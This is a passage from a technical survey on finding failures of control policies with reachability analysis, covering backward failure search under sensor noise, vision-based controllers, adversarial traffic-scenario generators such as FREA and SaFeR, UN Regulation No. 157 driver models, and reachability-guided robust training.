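Often no measurement passes the test in step 2, because at each one some control input would prevent failure, even if the policy under test would never apply it. In that case, the algorithm splits the range of control inputs into pieces and solves the game for one piece at a time. It accepts a measurement only if the policy's input at that measurement falls within the piece.

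The weak scalar policy with a sensor error of up to 0.15 needs this split. With the whole control range, the only measurements that qualify are ones that could come from a state already lost. With pieces 0.1 wide, the search can proceed like this:

| Target | Measurement queried | Policy's control | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.45 | −0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
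| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.3 | −0.025 to 0 |

After four queries, the target includes zero, so the tester can run the scenario forward. The state starts at zero, but the sensor reads −0.15, so the policy pushes up by 0.3. The disturbance adds 0.2, and the state moves to 0.5. Further disturbances take it to 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, which is in the disturbance winning set, and then through 1.6 to 2.8.

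With exact measurements, this policy is safe from every state within 0.4 of zero, so the failure depends on the sensor error. A policy with the same sensor could still avoid the failure by applying −2y up to the full control limit of 1, which would always keep the state within 0.5 of zero.

#### Why every failure it finds is real

Induction shows that the search yields an inner approximation of the policy failure set. The first target lies inside the disturbance winning set, from which the disturbance can make any policy fail, so the policy can fail from every state in that target. Now suppose the policy can fail from every state in the current target, and let x be a state that step 4 adds. At x, the sensor can return y, and the policy then applies the recorded input. By construction, some disturbance then takes the system into the target, so the policy can also fail from x.

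The exact recursion would consider every measurement at each step, while the search considers only one. The search therefore misses failures when that measurement is a poor choice, but it never reports a false failure.

A failure found by the search may not have been avoidable, though. Yang and Ozay look for failures that start outside the disturbance winning set, but their software computes only an inner approximation of that set. A starting state outside the approximation could still be inside the true set, where no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. They rely partly on choosing starting states far from danger.

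#### Why finding nothing proves nothing

The algorithm can stop before it reaches the required starting states even if the policy can fail from them. One cause is the choice of measurement. A measurement close to the starting states moves the search toward them, but it may be consistent with so few states in danger that the next target has no width and no further measurement qualifies. A measurement in the middle of the possible range gives a larger target but makes less progress. Yang and Ozay use a weighted average, 60% toward the starting states and 40% toward the centre.

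A search could also keep several measurements at each step and go back to the others when one leads nowhere. This would find more failures but take more computation, and finding none still wouldn't prove the policy safe. A search guaranteed to find a failure if one existed would verify the policy whenever it found none, but most verification problems with continuous states are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

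### Why the policy must have no memory

The search assumes that the policy's control input depends only on the latest measurement. Yang and Ozay show why with their six-state system, in which two starting states can produce the same noisy reading. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 to state 4. The safe action is "blue" in state 3 and "red" in state 4, but the sensor can't reliably distinguish the two states.

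Suppose a controller stores its first reading. It applies blue from then on if it starts in state 1 and red if it starts in state 2, and both choices are safe. If it starts in state 3 or 4, it has no earlier reading to use and applies blue, so it fails from state 4.

A backward search would wrongly conclude that the controller fails from state 2. It would find the failure from state 4 and step back to state 2, which always leads to state 4. But the controller applies red in state 4 if it arrived from state 2, and this avoids the failure. A controller without memory always applies the same input for the same reading, so each backward step is valid.

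This requirement excludes many practical controllers, such as proportional-integral controllers and those that filter measurements over time to reduce noise. The tester could add the controller's memory to the state, but this requires knowing how the controller updates it and makes the computation larger. It takes less computation to use the search to propose scenarios and then replay each one with the real controller. Any violation in the replay is a real failure, even if the reasoning that led to the scenario was invalid.

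### Failures that the search found

In the simplest experiment, a point drops by one unit per step toward an obstacle 14 units wide and can steer left or right by up to 1.2 units per step. The sensor can misread the point's horizontal position by up to one unit. Yang and Ozay tested three rule-based controllers and a neural network, and the search found a failure for each.

The failures usually occur near the line where a controller switches from going left to going right. The point is just on one side of the line, but the sensor places it on the other, so the controller steers back toward the line. This repeats until the point is too low to get around the obstacle. A controller could avoid this failure with the same sensor by continuing to one side. It would clear the obstacle in about seven steps even if the point started directly above the middle, and the point takes at least eleven steps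 to reach the obstacle.

It is hard to design a controller that has no such line. If a controller has no memory and must cross a region with an obstacle in the middle, its decisions have to change abruptly somewhere. A controller that remembered which side it had chosen could avoid the problem.

#### Two cars at an intersection

Two identical self-driving cars approach an intersection from 40 to 50 metres away without communicating. Each measures its own position to within 0.25 metres and the other car's to within 1 metre, then solves the same optimisation problem to decide which goes first. The car that can cross sooner gets priority, and the other slows down. A violation occurs if both cars are within 2 metres of the centre at more than 5 m/s.

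In dozens of simulations with random noise, the cars never collided, but the search found a collision after 27 steps of 0.2 seconds. The cars had identical positions and speeds, but measurement errors made each car's software calculate that it would arrive first, so both accelerated into the intersection.

#### A neural network that steers from camera images

In another experiment, a neural network steers a simulated car around a stationary truck. The network's input is a low-resolution camera image of 3,072 numbers, far too many dimensions for a backward search. Yang and Ozay therefore treat the camera and the network together as one policy whose input is a position, which reduces the search to two dimensions. The opponent can replace the true image with one taken up to 0.17 metres to the side and 0.05 metres forward or back.

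The training data came from a predictive controller that passes the truck on one side or the other. The network interpolates between these examples, so its steering changes sharply near the middle of the road. Small position errors there are enough to make the car hit the truck, although it avoids the truck in a typical run with random noise. The search took about 41 seconds.

It is less clear whether a real camera could produce these errors. The method treats the replacement image as the true image plus allowed noise, assuming that a small change in position changes the image by a limited amount. Yang and Ozay acknowledge that real cameras rarely satisfy this assumption. An object can enter or leave the frame when the car moves only a few centimetres.

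Failures can occur away from a switching line. A rule-based controller for a voltage converter switches between two modes and is meant to bring the output to 25 volts without overshooting to 28. In ten random simulations, the trajectories all slid along the switching line and stayed below the limit. The search found a failure after 132 steps in which the trajectory mostly stays away from that line, so a tester who examined only states near decision boundaries would have missed it.

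#### Run times and the comparison with S-TaLiRo

The table gives the total for the backward and forward phases of each search. The last column gives the result for S-TaLiRo, the random search tool, on the same problem.

| Problem | States | Steps to violation | Search time | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, three rule-based controllers | 2 | 15 | 22–24 s each | Failure for one of the three |
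| Obstacle, neural network | 2 | 14 | 21 s | No failure |
| Linear controller | 2 | 115 | 4,135 s | No failure |
| Voltage converter | 2 | 132 | 310 s | No failure |
| Two cars | 4 | 27 | 1,724 s | No failure in 50 iterations |
| Camera images | 2 | 28 | 41 s | Not run |
| Obstacle with a deadline | 3 | 50 | 250 s | No failure in 100 iterations |

The search took longest for the linear controller, although that controller has the simplest formula. It fails because it doesn't use all the control available, so the search had to split the control range, as in the scalar example.

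Yang and Ozay say that the comparison isn't fair because S-TaLiRo treats the dynamics as unknown, which is a harder problem. S-TaLiRo also ran very few iterations on the predictive controllers, which are slow to simulate. Fifty iterations for the two cars took almost 13 hours. The results show that these failures are hard to find by trial and error and that a known model is worth using, but not that one tool is better than the other.

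The researchers also generated 18 random obstacle courses for predictive controllers. Every search ended with a trajectory that hit an obstacle, but the researchers counted a search as a success only if its trajectory started in the required region. The search succeeded in 6 of the 11 two-dimensional problems, 4 of the 5 six-dimensional ones and 1 of the 2 ten-dimensional ones.

For comparison, they ran ten random simulations from each starting state that the search had found. Only 6 of the 180 runs ended in a violation. In every case, the search took less than a sixth as long as the ten simulations, because repeatedly solving the controller's optimisation problem takes longer than manipulating the sets. Only two of the problems were ten-dimensional, which is too few to tell much about how reliable the search is at that size.

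### Computing the policy failure set itself

A search that stops at one failure doesn't show how large the policy failure set is. Other methods approximate the whole set from the inside or the outside. Every point in an inner approximation is certified to fail, and every point outside an outer approximation is certified to pass.

#### Failing regions of a neural network

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) computes an inner approximation of the backward reachable set for a neural network policy. It starts with a state that the network steers into the target after a given number of steps, then uses an optimiser to find the closest state that misses the target. Every state closer than that one must reach the target, so these closer states form a certified box around the original. The union of many such boxes is the inner approximation.

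The same idea works in the scalar system with the weak policy and a constant push of 0.2. After five steps, a start at 0.5 ends at 3.6, which is unsafe. The nearest start that ends outside the unsafe set is 0.45, which ends at exactly 2.0. Every start less than 0.05 from 0.5 is therefore a certified failure.

The optimiser needs piecewise-linear constraints, so Sidrane and Tumova replace the nonlinear dynamics with upper and lower bounds. A state may then appear to miss the target even though the real system would reach it, which makes the box smaller but keeps it valid.

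One test of the method used a two-dimensional robot that a small neural network steers toward a goal. With 5 boxes per step, computing seven steps took 3.1 minutes and covered about 59% of the true set. With 15 boxes, it took 8.5 minutes and covered 88%, and with 25 it took 13.2 minutes and covered 94%. For one candidate region, 15 boxes were enough to prove that the robot reaches its goal, but 5 were not.

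The seventh step took more than half the total time, because the optimisation problem grows with every step. Sidrane and Tumova describe this growth as the method's main limit. They designed the method for reaching a goal without disturbances. A tester could use the unsafe set as the target and fix one sequence of disturbances in advance, as in the scalar example. Every box would then contain only states that really fail, but the result would omit states that fail only under a different sequence.

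#### Failure sets of controllers that use images

A grid solver for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation needs only the policy's control input at each grid point, which a simulator can supply without a formula for the policy. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses this approach to analyse a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing takes an image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a turning rate. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline.

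They rendered an image for each of about a million states in a flight simulator, ran the network on each image, and solved the equation on the resulting grid. The analysis included no opponent or sensor noise, so the set contains the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway in calm, fixed conditions.

Repeating the computation with perfect estimates of the state separates the network's errors from those of the steering formula. The failure set shrank. The network causes the failures from the states that dropped out, because the same formula succeeds from those states when its inputs are right.

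The shape of the set pointed to specific causes. It was larger on the right of the centreline, where the camera has a narrower view of the runway. It also had a bulge 110 metres along the runway from the origin. The researchers simulated a start from the bulge and found that the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. After they painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway. The failure also disappeared at night, when the marking is too dark to see, but the centreline was also hard to see then, which caused other failures near the left edge.

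The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, mostly to render images and run the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a trajectory from every grid state would have taken 67.5 days. A tester looking for one example wouldn't need to simulate every state. Random simulation found the runway-marking failure once in every 145 runs on average, or about every 15 minutes at six seconds per run. But the grid shows all the failing regions together, including ones the tester had no reason to look for.

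The researchers also analysed an indoor robot with five state variables. The computation took 6.5 days on a grid of about 24 million points. The robot tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, into a glass door and into a wall that it avoided once the researchers changed the wall's colour. They treated every state outside the obstacles as winnable because they considered the robot fully controllable. A robot already moving toward a nearby wall may be unable to stop, so they could have labelled a few unavoidable collisions as avoidable.

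Neither result is a guarantee, because the network's output between grid points is unknown. The analysis would miss a small visual feature that matters only between two neighbouring points. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) replaces the grid with the neural solver DeepReach to cover more conditions, such as different times of day and weather. It then uses the failures to retrain the controller and to train a detector that switches to a fallback controller.

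#### Worst-case errors in the state estimate

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, add an opponent who chooses both the disturbance and the error in the state estimate. With the policy fixed, the closed-loop dynamics are:

*dx/dt = f(x, π(x + e), w)*

Here e is the estimation error, which must stay within a stated bound. The max-min in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation becomes a minimum over e and w because the policy already determines the control.

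For a simple policy, the worst error can be found exactly, and the solution also gives the errors that cause each failure. For a neural network, the method calculates the range of outputs the network could produce at each state under any allowed error, then lets the opponent choose any control in that range. This can only make the opponent stronger, so the computed set contains the policy failure set, and every start outside the computed set is safe, apart from numerical error.

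The example for this method is a lunar rover that navigates in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. The example compares a predictive controller stored on a grid with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network's computed failure set was larger at every horizon. Part of the difference is due to imperfect imitation and part to loose bounds on the network's output, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse the network actually is.

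Random simulation of the predictive controller, with 10,000 runs from each grid state, missed many unsafe states that the reachability computation found. The estimates had settled within the first tenth of the runs, so more runs would probably not have helped. As in the scalar example, independent random errors tend to cancel, while the failures require errors that keep pushing in the same direction.

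Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets through the network and the dynamics. On a simplified rover problem with one obstacle, NNV's failure set was 1.9 times as large as theirs at a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. NNV simplifies the set at every step, and the added error accumulates. It took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. The comparison covers only one three-state problem, where a grid works well apart from the kind of numerical error that Vertovec and colleagues measured.

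For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from the network's mistakes on a test set of runway images. With bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of the observed errors, they verified that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting position. Each computation took 2 seconds or less.

Even with only 0.32% of errors outside the bounds, if the aircraft took 200 images during those 20 seconds and their errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one such error. The guarantee would then no longer apply, though one large error wouldn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

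With bounds covering 99.7% of the errors, the controller could fail from the same start. The researchers repeated the computation for other values of its two gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to distance and heading errors. A controller that reacted too strongly to distance overcorrected when the position estimate was wrong, and one that reacted too strongly to heading could let the aircraft drift off the runway while its estimated heading looked correct. Some combinations of gains between these extremes remained safe.

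Those safe combinations show that the original failure was avoidable with the same imperfect sensor. The usual two-player game can't show this because it gives the controller the exact state. Lin and colleagues leave a version with imperfect measurements to future work. Until testers can solve that version, finding another controller that passes with the same sensor errors is more direct evidence. If none of the combinations had been safe, however, a controller with a different structure might still have avoided the failure.

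## Learned safe sets in traffic scenarios and policy training

Searching backward requires equations of motion for everything in the scene, and traffic with a dozen cars has too many state variables for that. Developers of driving tests often train an adversary instead, a simulated car that learns by trial and error how to make the tested car fail. If the adversary is rewarded only for collisions, it learns to cause crashes that no driver could avoid. FREA and SaFeR, two scenario generators, try to prevent this by learning from driving data which states the tested car can still avoid a collision from, and then discouraging the adversary from forcing the car out of those states.

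### How FREA learns the region

*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) defines the **largest feasible region** as the states from which some driving policy can still avoid a collision. A state scores 18 if another car is within 0.1 metres of the tested car, and −1 otherwise. The value of a state is the highest score on the trajectory that follows under the best policy. A positive value therefore means a collision is unavoidable, which is the opposite of the sign convention in the earlier sections.

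Chen and colleagues estimate this value from 300,000 recorded steps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two driving programs each supplied 100,000 steps in ordinary traffic, and one, Expert, supplied another 100,000 among cars trained to get in its way. One neural network learns the value after a given action, using a discounted form of the reachability equation, and a second learns the value of the state.

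The state's value should equal the value after the best possible action, but the data contain only the actions that the two programs took. Training therefore counts an error nine times as heavily when an action turned out better than the state's estimated value as when it turned out worse. This pulls the estimate toward the value of the best recorded actions, though it stays slightly below.

Suppose half the recorded actions in some state lead to safety, with a value of −1, and half lead to a collision, with a value of 18. The best fit is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18 = 0.9, which is positive, so the state counts as infeasible even though half the actions were safe. Under an exact fit, the state would count as feasible only if at least two-thirds of the recorded actions were safe. With a collision score of 12 instead of 18, about 57% would be enough. The learned boundary therefore depends on the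 collision score, although the score shouldn't affect which collisions are avoidable.

Chen and colleagues also tried a score of 12, with a distance threshold of 0.5 metres. Both settings kept the average value near zero, which they treat as a sign of a good fit, so they chose between them by comparing the regions they produced in the same traffic scenes. They acknowledge that the region is unstable under different settings and attribute this to limited data.

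### How FREA limits the adversary

The attacking car learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It receives a reward for approaching a point on the tested car's route, a bonus for coming within 2 metres of that point, and a penalty for hitting other background cars. It receives no reward for hitting the tested car.

PPO gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the attacker's usual behaviour. FREA uses this advantage only if the tested car is inside the feasible region both before and after the action. Otherwise it replaces the advantage with a term based on the change in the tested car's value, which is meant to make the attacker give way. The printed formula has the wrong sign for this purpose, so anyone reimplementing it should check that the update lowers the value.

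Chen and colleagues ran the attackers at junctions in two simulated towns, with Expert driving the tested car. They compared FREA with the same attacker without the region ("PPO"), with a version that only subtracts a penalty from the reward when the tested car leaves the region ("FPPO-RS"), and with KING, which optimises the other cars' trajectories directly. The last two columns give the distance between the cars when the tested car first became infeasible on the way to a collision.

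| Attacker | Collisions, Town05 | Collisions, Town02 | Distance, Town05 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | Not run | 7.5 m | Not run |
| PPO | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.6 m | 12.4 m |
| FPPO-RS | 11.3% | 24.3% | 9.1 m | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 m | 4.9 m |

FREA produced about as many near misses as FPPO-RS, more than ordinary traffic and fewer than the unrestricted attacker. Near misses were identified by the time left before a collision and by how soon one car crossed a point after the other had left it.

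A low collision rate alone doesn't make a test fair, since ordinary traffic caused almost no collisions. But in every run without a collision, the attack was avoidable, because the tested car avoided it. The attack was therefore avoidable in at least 95% of FREA's runs in Town05, compared with at least 62.5% of PPO's. It is harder to tell whether the remaining collisions were avoidable, because the distances in the table come from the same network that guided FREA's attacker. An attacker trained to score well on a network's estimates will tend to do so even where those estimates are wrong.

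The transfer results are better evidence that the tests are useful. Chen and colleagues trained attackers against one driving program, Expert, and tried them on another, a learned planner called PlanT. In Town05, PlanT's collision rate was 61% against the PPO attacker trained on Expert and 45% against the one trained on PlanT itself. With FREA, the rates were 10% and 9%, so the choice of training opponent made little difference. A tester could therefore use one set of FREA attackers to compare several policies.

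Some of the attacks were still unreasonable. In one, the attacker, which has no map, crossed a solid yellow line. In another, it missed and then reversed for a second attempt.

### SaFeR chooses the attack step by step

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a traffic model trained on recorded driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The model predicts a car's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word, choosing among 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. SaFeR takes the attacking car's 20 most probable movements and calculates where the two cars would be after each one. If the tested car could still avoid a collision, the movement's loss is the distance between the cars. If not, the loss is the learned value plus 50. SaFeR picks the movement with the lowest loss.

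Suppose three movements would leave the cars 6, 3 and 1 metres apart, with values of −0.5, −0.1 and 4. Their losses are 6, 3 and 54, so the attacker chooses the movement that leaves the cars 3 metres apart and rejects the one that would make a crash unavoidable. If every movement had a positive value, the attacker would choose the one with the lowest value.

The feasible region again comes from 300,000 recorded steps. Two learned planners, SMART and DiffusionPlanner, each drove 100,000 steps among cars that the traffic model controlled, and SMART drove another 100,000 against an existing attack generator, SAFE-SIM. The collision score is 16 and the weighting is four to one, so by the earlier calculation a state counts as feasible only if at least four-fifths of the recorded actions in it are safe.

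Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR on 1,000 scenes from each of two datasets of real driving, Waymo and nuPlan. In the first run of each scene, the tested car replays its recorded trajectory without reacting, which gives the collision rate. In the second, DiffusionPlanner drives the tested car, which gives the solution rate, meant to show how often a collision can be avoided. The table gives the collision rate followed by the solution rate.

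| Generator | Waymo | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% / 51.0% | 61.7% / 53.4% |
| FREA | 53.6% / 71.9% | 59.0% / 69.1% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% / 54.9% | 74.9% / 61.5% |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% / 32.4% | 87.7% / 31.0% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% / 86.5% | 75.7% / 80.1% |
| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% / 52.7% | Not run |

In a good test, a car that doesn't react crashes and a competent one gets through. If the rates for both conditions cover all 1,000 Waymo scenes, at least 62.6% of SaFeR's tests meet both, because 23.9% fail the first and 13.5% fail the second. No other method's share on Waymo could exceed 54.9%. SaFeR's lead is less certain on nuPlan, where its share is at least 55.8%, but FREA's could be as high as 59.0% and SAFE-SIM's as high as 61.5%.

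Removing the region cut the solution rate from 86.5% to 52.7%. This is stronger evidence than FREA's distances because it comes from a car driving through the scene rather than from the learned network. However, DiffusionPlanner also drove a third of the steps used to learn the region, so the region may partly reflect what this planner can handle. ADV-BMT's low solution rate shows only that DiffusionPlanner didn't avoid most of the collisions, although Cui and colleagues conclude from it that most were unavoidable.

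Limiting the attacker to probable movements also affects the results. The collision rate fell to 20.3% with only 10 candidate movements and rose to 80.5% with 100, but using 100 also more than tripled the mismatch between the speeds of the generated and recorded cars.

### Which wrong verdicts a learned region can produce

Both papers argue that data collected under one fixed driving policy reveal only a subset of the largest feasible region. This is right for exact values, because any state from which one policy survives is feasible. In the earlier braking example, at a closing speed of 20 m/s and under the worst disturbance, the best policy needs a gap of 50 metres, while a policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 100 metres. A region learned only from the second policy's data would label every gap between 50 and 100 metres infeasible. The generator would then steer its attacks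 away from those gaps, and a tester would excuse crashes that better braking could have prevented.

Mixing data from several drivers and weighting it toward the better actions reduces this bias. But if none of the drivers swerves onto the hard shoulder, the data contains no direct evidence that swerving would work.

The argument about subsets also doesn't guarantee that a learned region can only be too small. The network has to estimate values for states that the data don't cover, and its estimates can be too favourable. The definition also minimises over the tested car's policies without maximising over what the other cars might do, so the learned value depends on how those cars behaved in the data. Two-thirds of FREA's data came from ordinary traffic. With a short gap, a crash may be avoidable if the car ahead drives normally but unavoidable if it brakes hard, so the learned region can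 extend beyond the robust safe set. A tester would then blame the policy for a crash that no policy is guaranteed to prevent.

Several attackers at once make this worse because FREA assesses the threat from each attacking car separately. If one car brakes ahead while another blocks the next lane, each may leave an escape route that the other closes.

Both generators can also hide a failure. Suppose the attack is fair but the tested car leaves the feasible region because it brakes too late. The attacker's objective then switches to bringing the car back to safety, so the mistake may never lead to a crash and the policy may pass the test. A tester should therefore record every step at which the value turns positive and check whether the attacker's movement or the tested car's response caused the change.

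The checks on the learned regions are mostly visual. Chen and colleagues show that the infeasible area grows as the tested car speeds up, and Cui and colleagues show that it grows with the attacker's speed and stretches along the direction of travel. A region half the correct size could show the same patterns. Neither paper compares its region with one computed from a vehicle model, although a grid solver could compute one for a simple model of two cars.

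### A trajectory as proof

A tester can avoid relying on a learned region by finding an actual escape. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first optimise the attack against a tested car that does not react. They then fix the attacker's trajectory and search for a response that avoids a collision and stays on the road.

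The tested car can't respond until the attack is observable. For example, when the car ahead brakes, the tested car must keep to its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the braking exceeds 2 m/s², and the braking only counts if it stays above that level for at least 0.4 seconds. Without this rule, the optimiser could slow the tested car before there was anything to react to.

If the search finds a response, the attack was avoidable in the vehicle model, even if a neural network estimates otherwise, but a failed search doesn't prove that the attack was unavoidable. The optimiser also has access to the attacker's future movements, so it might steer left only because the attacker is about to move right. Zeng and colleagues therefore run a second check with a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information. Their tests measured validity independently of the generator's own specification,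 and the method's rate of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a conventional weighted objective tuned for each scenario type.

### The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators also have to decide which collisions a car should avoid. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if that car holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second.

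Multiplying by v gives a minimum gap of v²/12 + 0.35v metres. The first term is the boundary from the braking example with full braking of 6 m/s² and no disturbance, and the second is the distance covered during a 0.35-second delay. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a collision counts as preventable if the gap is more than 40.3 metres. If the other car could also brake at 2 m/s² after cutting in, the tested car would need a gap of about 61 metres.

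The regulation assumes a much stronger disturbance from a car that is already ahead. The system must avoid a collision even if that car brakes as hard as it can, unless the car has just cut in closer than the minimum following distance.

The regulation also contains a model of a competent and careful human driver, as described in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022). After noticing a cut-in, this driver lifts off the accelerator for 0.75 seconds, then takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the driver needs a gap of about 46 metres when noticing the danger to avoid a collision.

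Each model represents a single policy, so it too identifies only a subset of the collisions that some policy could avoid. This is deliberate, because the subset sets a minimum standard that a manufacturer can check with a short calculation. But "unpreventable" then means only that the model driver would have crashed. Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre object that the model drivers wait for an emergency and then brake hard, whereas a defensive driver eases off earlier. They propose a driver model that brakes gently in anticipation. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* reports that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios, and that a proposal to amend the regulation includes the new model.

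### Training against avoidable attacks

Unavoidable crashes are unhelpful in training as well as in testing, because a policy can't learn which action to take if every action ends in a crash. Chen and colleagues trained driving policies in different kinds of traffic and tested them against FREA's attackers. In Town05, the collision rate was 39% for policies trained in ordinary traffic, 36% for those trained against unrestricted attackers, and 31% for those trained against FREA's attackers. In Town02, the rates were 79%, 79% and 73%. The gains are modest, and the policies that did best were tested against the same kind of attacker they had trained against.

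A tester who has a model of the machine can derive the disturbance directly from a computed value function. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HJARL. Before training begins, HJARL solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid for one or more disturbance bounds. In each training run, it picks one of the solutions and applies the worst disturbance, as determined by that solution's gradient, while PPO improves the policy. It favours weak disturbances at first to avoid overwhelming the policy.

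HJARL was compared with two methods that learn the disturbance as well as the policy. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains one adversary network alongside the policy, and RAP trains a population of adversaries so that the policy doesn't adapt to just one.

#### The reach-avoid game

In the first task, a defender has to catch an attacker before the attacker reaches a destination. Each player has a two-dimensional position, so the game has four state variables, few enough to solve it on a grid. The defender moves 1.5 times as fast as the attacker. HJARL trains the defender, and the computed value function determines the attacker's moves.

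However, the gradient that should direct the attacker is almost zero when the game starts from a state where the defender can win. The attacker has no winning move, so it stands still and the defender learns little. Hu and colleagues solved this by using a second value function, for a game with no defender, to keep the attacker moving toward the destination.

The trained defenders from HJARL and RAP won from nearly the same starting states that the grid solution predicts. RARL's defender lost from some states where it should have won. HJARL's critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, also closely matched the boundary of the computed winning region. Hu and colleagues attribute the poorer match of the other two methods' critics to the adversary changing throughout training.

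Two small wheeled robots then played the same game in an arena 2 metres across, from seven starts where the defender could win under optimal control. Against an attacker that followed a value function, HJARL's defender won six games, RAP's five and RARL's four. Against an attacker steered by a person, they won four, three and two. With seven games each, a difference of one game is weak evidence. The automatic attacker followed the value function for a game with no defender, so it did not try to dodge. That may be why every defender did worse against a person.

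#### The quadrotor

The second task was to stabilise a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. That is too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues computed the value function for only six, the three angles and their rates of change. The resulting disturbance twists the drone in the worst way for its orientation but does not depend on its position or speed. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, before the drone crashed or the run ended.

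| Training method | Computed disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJARL | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| PPO without an adversary | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| RARL | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| RAP | 257 | 802 | 675 |

HJARL led by a large margin only in the first column, where the disturbances come from the same set of value functions used in its training. Plain PPO did best under random disturbances, and RAP matched HJARL under constant ones. Each figure averages 30 runs, and most of the standard deviations are above 400 steps, so small differences mean little.

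The disturbance bounds raise the same question of fairness as the traffic generators. Hu and colleagues used 21 bounds, from zero to twice the control limit. If we ignore the coupling between the axes, a disturbance that exceeds the control limit can keep the drone's rotation accelerating in one direction whatever the policy does. Ten of the bounds are above that limit, so part of the training and part of the first column's test probably involved games that no policy could be sure of winning.

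Other methods learn the safety value function along with the policy, so they don't need a grid. Hu and colleagues cite ISAACS, a 2023 method that combines a discounted safety equation with adversarial disturbances. They note, however, that its value function is hard to verify, like those of other neural solvers.
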